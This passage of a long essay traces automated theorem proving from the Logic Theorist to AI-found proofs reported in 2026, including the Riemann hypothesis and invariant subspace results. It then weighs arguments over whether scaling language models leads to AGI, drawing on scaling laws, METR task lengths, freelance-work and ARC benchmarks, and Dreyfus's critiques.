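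ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by more than about √x × ln x / 25, once x is above 2,657. For a million, that is a limit of 550. People had counted the primes a long way past a million, but no amount of counting could establish the limit for every x.

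On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and identified a situation in number theory where they might work again. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

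His example builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, one constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100 and each of these zeros is tenfold, there are at most ten solutions, because a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. One recognises a repeated zero by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude instead proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition, and a sum over the numbers up to X would need a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million.

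Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, announced that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

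1. The formal statement in Mathlib, which experts had vetted earlier, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

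Only the first item requires people to understand any mathematics, and then only the statement. Quanta Magazine quotes an expert who could not understand Alpöge's summary: "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Hardly anyone expected the result. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Claude had estimated a 0.05% chance of success within a 40-day window. These forecasters were too cautious, unlike Simon, who had promised too much too soon.

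### The invariant subspace problem

People contributed much less to the next famous result, which is about operators. An operator is a rule that maps each point of a space to a point in the same space and preserves addition and scaling. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated operator into simple parts.

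With infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. One example is the operator that shifts an infinite sequence of numbers one place to the right, so that (a, b, c, …) becomes (0, a, b, …), on the space of sequences whose squares have a finite sum. If the shifted sequence is a multiple of the original, a has to be zero, then b, then c, and so on. The shift therefore leaves no line in place. But it turns every sequence that begins with a zero into another that begins with a zero. These sequences form an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the operator maps into itself.

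The problem was whether every bounded operator on this space has an invariant subspace. An operator is bounded if it never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor. The subspace has to be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its sequences of points, and it can't be just the origin or the whole space. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read published operators with no such subspace, but only on Banach spaces without the notion of angle that Hilbert spaces have, so the problem stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

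On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof showing that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. An internal Claude model had constructed a counterexample, an operator built from linked blocks that maps no nontrivial closed subspace into itself. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

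The auditors rebuilt the proof from its 3,753 lines of source files and ran it through three separate checkers. They also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces and not only Banach spaces, which is easy to get wrong. When they deleted the word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed to compile, as it should, because the theorem is false without that word. For any point x, the finite combinations of x, its image, the image of its image and so on form a collection that the operator maps into itself and that is too small to fill the space.

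The check also means that two papers posted in 2023, one by Enflo and one by the mathematician Charles Neville, must be wrong. Both claimed that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace.

Anthropic named Claude as the author, which would have pleased the Logic Theorist's makers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which says that only humans should get credit. David Holmes, who helped to write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several things, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions. Claude had the idea for the operator but can't be embarrassed if somebody finds an error. Once these parts of authorship are separated, much of the argument is about what the word "author" means.

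### How the methods changed

The Logic Theorist and Gelernter's program could take only steps that their rules allowed, so everything they proved was true, but they rarely found anything worth proving. Language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text, can propose nearly any idea that a mathematician might, including ideas from distant fields, but nothing prevents them from proposing nonsense.

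Laboratories deal with this partly through training. They give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way write out long stretches of working, including false starts and changes of plan, before they answer. A proof checker can then reject anything invalid.

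In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggested extra points and lines and a rule-based program deduced what followed. The rule-based part resembled Gelernter's program. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the main contest for school students. That July a DeepMind system that wrote its proofs in Lean, together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in English.

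### Whether the Logic Theorist was a step on the road

A first step is worth more if it teaches people how to take the next one, and the Logic Theorist's record on this is mixed. To write it, Newell, Shaw and Simon invented a way of storing data in linked lists, which John McCarthy built into Lisp, the main language of AI research for decades. Their method of replacing a goal with simpler goals is also how people usually work in Lean. They also proposed using imperfect judgement to guide a search through too many possibilities to check one by one, which describes a modern system fairly well.

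The judgement in a modern system comes from a trained neural network, to which the Logic Theorist contributed nothing. The design of these networks came largely from work on translation. Lean's logic is a type theory, and Russell devised the first type theory to keep contradictions out of mathematics. *Principia Mathematica*, the book on which Newell and Simon tested the Logic Theorist, has therefore probably contributed more to the proofs of 2026 than the program has.

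Wang described how machines would come to prove difficult new theorems better than Simon did. In a 1960 paper, he suggested that machines first help write out the proofs of known theorems in full formal detail, to prepare for finding difficult new ones. People spent years building Mathlib in much this way, and Alpöge's proof depends directly on it. Wang didn't foresee that the new ideas would come from a program trained on ordinary text.

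Simon's second prediction has come true, about 59 years late. Dreyfus's doubts about adding more rules of thumb look sound, since nobody reached these results by improving the Logic Theorist. But he also held that digital computers could manage complex formal activities only to a small extent, and he was wrong about both mathematics and chess.

The concession reply now has the example that Ashby thought he had in 1963. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls the proof the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yates is at least as enthusiastic as Ashby was, but this proof exists, is new and came partly from a machine. The invariant subspace problem is a better example of a machine discovering an important proof, because the Riemann proof, as Quanta Magazine notes, seems to have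 needed its human guide, unlike other recent AI results.

A sceptic could still say that among hundreds of famous open problems, AI has solved the few that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky accepts that this doubt was reasonable for earlier results, but says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, more often than any other problem. Solving it is therefore much stronger evidence than a success picked out afterwards.

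### Where nobody can check the answer

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many tasks can't be definitely tested, including most of what people do with ordinary language.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of every thousand attempts on average. In 5,000 attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which a perfect checker will identify. But if the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 50 wrong answers will pass along with about five correct ones, so an answer that passes has only about a one in eleven chance of being right. Without a checker, the chance is one in a thousand. A model can therefore get much better results in a field where answers can be checked reliably than in one where they can't, even if it is equally capable in both.

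Bad checking does similar damage in training, because rewarding a model for wrong answers makes it produce more of them. Someone judging business plans or medical advice may take years to learn which were good, and may never find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

The Riemann proof gives some evidence of this. The checkers could confirm that it was valid, but they didn't test whether anyone could follow it, and it is dreadful to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. But Alpöge says that he gave up on making it readable and let it grow, and he suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so the length is partly his own doing. The invariant subspace proof is far shorter, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published an explanation of it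 for human readers.

There is also good reason to expect some of the ability to carry over beyond mathematics. A proof checker can reject a false step, but it can't identify which valid steps are worth taking, and blind attempts could not have produced a proof 17 million lines long. A person or a model had to judge that a chain of theta lifts was promising long before there was a finished proof to check, and Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of contributions that amazed him as much. This judgement is close to what Dreyfus called telling the essential from the accidental, and training with a checker can evidently produce it within mathematics. Proving more theorems will not show whether a model also has it when the subject is a contract or a quarrel.

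## Large language models: whether past gains predict further ones

The models behind the proofs of 2026 also write contracts, translate speech and build spreadsheets. Their makers hope that more training will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critics answer, much as Dreyfus did in 1965, that a method can keep producing better results without ever reaching that goal.

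### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In the first stage, pretraining, it is trained on an enormous amount of text, mostly from books and the internet. It learns the same way a translation network does, with a penalty of −ln p for each token, except that p is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

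A pretrained model can continue a text, but may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement, which makes successful responses more likely. At first, people rewarded the responses they liked. Developers now rely increasingly on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code that must pass tests. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, training on such tasks accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers.

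A model's weights stay fixed after training, so doing a job doesn't change them. The model can still use whatever is in the current conversation or in notes it has saved.

### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the average penalty falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version of this scaling law in 2022, based on more than 400 trained models. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the average penalty L is about

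L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is an estimate of how unpredictable text is. No model can always guess the next word, because the writer could have chosen a different one. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little text.

With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, L is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.937. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers L to 1.814. That halves the part of the penalty that training can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124. The typical probability that the model gives the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and under this formula it can never pass 18.5%.

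So the law describes steps that keep shrinking toward a limit, but the limit is on predicting text, and ability may not follow the same curve. Suppose only one token in 200 depends on difficult reasoning, such as the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. If the model's probability for those tokens rose from 1% to 90%, the average penalty, L, would fall by only about 0.02. A tiny improvement in L could therefore accompany a large improvement in reasoning, or none. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of AGI forecasts, calls the apparent predictability of scaling a misunderstanding of the research and sees "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AGI.

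Reinforcement learning has no well-established public law of this kind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that people use the prestige of the pretraining trend to justify confidence in reinforcement learning. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like the one between earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models.

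### Ladders, towers and first steps

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, adapted Dreyfus's image in The New Yorker in 2012. He wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of such networks, had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Fortune, 2025), Marcus made a similar argument without the ladder. He says that investors have spent about half a trillion dollars on a premise he always doubted, and that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI. The article quotes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. By that December, Marcus was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). This image is more hopeful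 than the ladder, since a dress rehearsal usually comes just before the first performance.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the phrase "first-step fallacy" in her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, as the first of four mistakes behind overconfident forecasts. Bergstrom and West apply it to language models in *The First-Step Fallacy*, without mentioning Dreyfus or the tree. They are right that recent progress doesn't make further progress inevitable. But the first excuse they mock is that the models can't do maths yet and will only get better. Within about two years, the models had got much better at maths.

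Bergstrom and West also expect models to get worse when they train on text that other models wrote. They compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, until only static is left. Models do degrade this way when nobody filters the text. In reinforcement learning, however, a program keeps the correct answers and discards the rest, so a model can improve by training on its own output.

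The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) gives a version closer to Dreyfus's in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. People who want to reach the moon build taller and taller towers, then switch to a hot air balloon, which goes much higher but can't get there either, and finally discover rockets. Carlini used to think language models were like the tower. He now objects that physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail, while nobody has found such a law for language models. He says critics only name limits they think the models won't pass, and then name new ones.

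Carlini asks sceptics to name in advance a limit they think language models won't pass, and he suggests some candidates. The one he thought might hold was that language models can't generate new knowledge. The proofs of 2026 showed that they can, at least in mathematics. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and he still believed that something fundamental would get in the way, but had "no earthly idea" what.

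The lack of a known law against further progress is weaker evidence than it sounds. Feigenbaum and Feldman cited it in 1963, and the methods they were defending stalled anyway. A critic can argue that progress will stall without citing a law of physics, but has to name an obstacle and explain why more training won't remove it.

### What the critics think is missing

Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, says that around three quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up language models will lead to AGI. These experts don't all have the same obstacle in mind.

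For Patel, it is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this overlooks that people are useful because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their work, or a new one when the laboratory prepares its slides differently. He points out that companies pay experts to create tasks for models to practise using web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn these skills on their own.

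This is good evidence about the models of 2025, but it doesn't show that they were near the top of a tree. Patel himself expects AGI within a decade or two. One reader replied that a model might do well enough by keeping notes, and that thousands of copies could learn a job faster than a person by pooling their experience, even if each copy learned slowly. The reader admitted that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

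A related obstacle is sample efficiency, the amount of experience needed to learn something. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay of November 2025, uses the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the computer game StarCraft II. After studying human games, AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so the program needed over 2,500 times as much. Language models are no better. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, about a ten-thousandth of the text in the scaling example above.

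Inefficient learning limits a model only where experience is scarce or too expensive. The essay gives the example of psychotherapy, where very few sessions are recorded. It also cites Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious objection to scaling up the same method, but it assumes that the method won't become more efficient. The essay is much less convincing when it says that language models have never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. It treats this as a fundamental failure that scaling won't fix, but six months later OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

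Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. He said in May 2025 that scaling them up was "just not going to" lead to human-level AI (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). He has also called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world because almost none can predict the results of their own actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He wants to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. They would learn from video and other data as well as text, and predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. His company has raised over a billion dollars for this, so he has a stake in the outcome, as do his opponents.

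Transformer reports mixed evidence on whether predicting text can produce a world model by itself. A small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. But a network that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible streets. The description "completely helpless" also looks too strong by late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, while the other models listed scored between 28% and 39%. Acting in a simulation is easier than working in a real kitchen, though.

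The last obstacle is reliability. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys mistakes that persist even in seemingly simple situations. A model that can prove a hard theorem but occasionally gets an easy sum wrong is difficult to trust with a company's accounts without supervision.

### If AGI needs a new idea

Some people building these systems partly agree with the critics. Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common conclusion that such doubts mean AGI must be far off.

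Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which a situation that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T / (T + t). The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, so T was 9. The chance of waiting more than three further years for an equally big advance is 9/12, so there is a one-in-four chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches one in four after a little over five years. Many people expect AGI from language models alone in about the same time.

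The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If AGI needs something as new as neural networks were in the 1950s, T is about 70, and the chance of such an advance reaches one in four after 23 years. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need something that new, because the brain is a neural network. A bigger problem is that the formula gives the wait for the next big advance, which may not be the one AGI needs. Expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists, were an important new approach in their day but turned out not to lead to AGI.

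Alexander also argues that new methods tend to take over where old ones stop, so a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what the next method will be. A chart of the greatest height anyone had reached would have kept rising through balloons, aeroplanes and rockets, even though rockets weren't developed from balloons. But the changeover can be slow. Translation by hand-written rules ran into trouble in the 1960s, and the statistical method that replaced it didn't arrive until the late 1980s. Alexander could fairly reply that translation research had little money then, whereas AI now has more money and researchers than ever, and AI increasingly does some of the research.

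### Longer tasks and the cost of mistakes

The simplest reply to the critics is that the trend has held. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with similar rates in nine areas. At that rate, AI systems would progress from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks in about three years.

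Nobody would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Ord found that METR's results fit a simple model in which a system has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. If it completes eight-hour tasks half the time, the model implies that it completes tasks of about two and a half hours 80% of the time, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* puts the 80% length somewhat lower, at a quarter of the 50% length.)

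This gap is large, but it could close. Going from seven minutes to eight hours takes about six doublings, or three and a half years at the current rate. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes almost two more years. So if both the trend and the model hold, unreliability only delays the systems. The model might not hold at very high reliability, where there is little data, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

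### A test made from freelance jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses messier work. It collects 240 real projects that people completed, mostly through the freelance website Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, some took over 100, and the average price was about $630. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that nobody can train a model on them.

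An AI system receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare this version with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 95 projects. Three other models in the same comparison scored between 18% and 21%.

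In 2025 the systems were closer to doing such work than their low score made them seem. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is bad. A system that gets each part right 70% of the time succeeds on about 3% of projects, while one that gets each part right 92% of the time succeeds on about 43%. Steady improvement on the parts can therefore look like almost no progress for years and then like a sudden leap. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed steady improvement in 2025 when they compared the systems with each other rather than with people.

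The rise is also evidence about a forecast in *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forum post, that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize" beyond areas where answers are easy to check. The index relies on human evaluators because work such as an architect's drawings can't be checked mechanically, as a proof can. Either training on checkable tasks did carry over to this work, or developers found a way to train on work like it. *A Bear Case* also said that its other predictions might be invalidated if mathematics were solved. Mathematics isn't solved, but AI has gone much further in it than the author expected.

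It would be a mistake to extend the line to 100% and call the result AGI. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, because these are hard to test in a standard way. Such work also depends most on the abilities LeCun and Patel think are missing. A system could score 100% and still be unable to look after a difficult client for a year. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls benchmarks probably necessary but insufficient evidence of AGI, and points out that machines have outperformed people at narrow tasks for decades.

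A rising test score can refute a claim that the systems will never do the work in the test, and it can make claims about similar work more or less likely. It can't show how much of the progress still needed lies outside the test.

### Intelligence without a single scale

Describing AI progress as a distance covered assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) dispute in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, they think any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

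For example, suppose a machine scores 9 at mathematics and 2 at housework, and a person scores 5 at each. If the two skills count equally, the machine has the higher average, 5.5 to 5. If housework counts double, the person has the higher average, 5 to about 4.3, and no experiment can show which weighting is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", much better than people at some things and worse at others, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. One bizarre mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. But a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that the same score may suggest in a person.

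*A Bear Case* rejects the comparison with human weaknesses. It argues that a language model can be excellent at one task and bad at another that is almost the same, even though any person who could do the first could do the second. If so, the model has isolated abilities close to its training examples rather than an unfamiliar kind of intelligence. Researchers can test this by changing a task slightly and checking whether the model can still do it.

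The argument about scales supports Dreyfus against the people he was criticising in 1965, because their talk of "displacement toward the ultimate goal" makes sense only if progress runs along a single line. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that there is a sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, so they reject the discontinuity thesis. Their view is closer to Armer's n-dimensional continuum than to anything Dreyfus wrote.

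Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also makes the modern tree objection harder to state. They write that there is "no well-defined summit", so a critic who says that language models will never reach AGI has to say what would count as AGI. Patel defines it as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Given a goal like that, whether the current approach will reach it is still a meaningful question, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't help either side answer it.

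They may also overstate how hard it will be to compare machines with people. If the machine in the example improves to 6 at housework, it is ahead of the person on both abilities, however the two are weighted. With thousands of abilities this may never happen completely, but the disagreement shrinks as people remain better at fewer things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google, suggests a sensible way to track this, using a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match, so that one strong ability needn't hide the lack of another.

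### What Dreyfus wrote about neural networks

Dreyfus's main target was the attempt to write down the rules of intelligent behaviour. Language models don't use such rules, so their success doesn't refute that part of his argument. If anything, it supports Dreyfus and Dreyfus's 1988 suggestion that people and machines might act intelligently without a theory of the world. But the brothers also had doubts about neural networks.

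They tell the story of the perceptron, a simple learning network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. By 1959 he was calling it the first machine capable of original ideas. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that perceptrons with one layer have severe limits. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b are each greater than t. Since t isn't negative, a + b is also greater than t, so the unit fires when both inputs are 1, when it shouldn't.

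No amount of training can overcome this limit, but it disappears when the network has a second layer. It is the kind of limit Carlini asks critics to produce. Minsky and Papert said that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". Most researchers took the matter as settled, but modern language models have dozens of layers. Papert made much the same mistake about networks in the book that he had accused Dreyfus of making about computers a year earlier, when he said Dreyfus judged them all by the first feeble ones.

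When networks with several layers became popular in the 1980s, the Dreyfus brothers warned that they might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". Supporters were confident that networks would eventually manage step-by-step reasoning, which reminded the brothers of the excuses of the 1960s. The suspicion behind the tree objection was reasonable in this case, but networks did eventually manage such reasoning, as the proofs of 2026 show.

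The brothers worried mainly about generalisation. A network trained on examples should treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but it is unclear what counts as the same type. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. Both are correct, but people tend to agree about which answers are reasonable. The brothers suggested that a network might share this sense of what is reasonable only if it had a brain-like structure, human needs and emotions, and a human-like body.

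Language models suggest that this is too strong. They have no bodies, but they learn from text by people who do, and from it they learn much of what people find relevant or similar. The brothers didn't consider this route. They were right, though, that a network can use a different definition of the type from ours without anyone noticing until it gives a strange answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe an example. Changes to a picture too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, and in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see.

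### Telling a tall tree from a workable route

Someone near the bottom of a very tall tree and someone on a workable route to the moon would both report steady progress. A higher score on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence that language models are on a workable route, as the easy successes of the early programs were for those programs. An observation is useful if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

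| What to observe | If the method is a tall tree | If the route is workable |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of task, which nobody trained for | Scores drop sharply each time | The drop gets smaller with each generation of models |
| Learning a new skill | Each skill needs its own large set of practice tasks | A manual and a few corrections are enough |
| Months in the same job | The system is no better in the sixth month than in the first | It improves about as a new employee would |
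| Long tasks | The 99% length stalls while the 50% length grows | Both lengths grow together |
| The price of further gains | Equal gains cost more and more, until nobody can afford them | Better methods keep the cost within reach |

The best evidence on new tasks comes from the ARC-AGI series of tests. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares scores on the first version with scores on the harder second one. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think fell from 96.0% to 84.6% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 93.0% to 68.8%. The survey finds that the best models are narrowing this gap, which suggests that the current approach is workable. However, one of the best entries in a contest with strict limits on computing scored only 24% on the second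 version. Much of the gain may therefore come from spending more on computing.

The two versions also share a format, in which developers can generate endless practice puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by the organisers, says that this new sort of overfitting helps the models, but that nobody can measure by how much. The third version, from 2026, is interactive, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports a gap between people and AI eight times as large as on the first version. How fast later models close that gap, and how much practice on similar tasks they need, will be better evidence than another high score on the grids.

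The organisers say that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This test is demanding and may measure the wrong thing. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, even a system far more capable than people could always have a few odd blind spots, and somebody could always use them to invent such a task.
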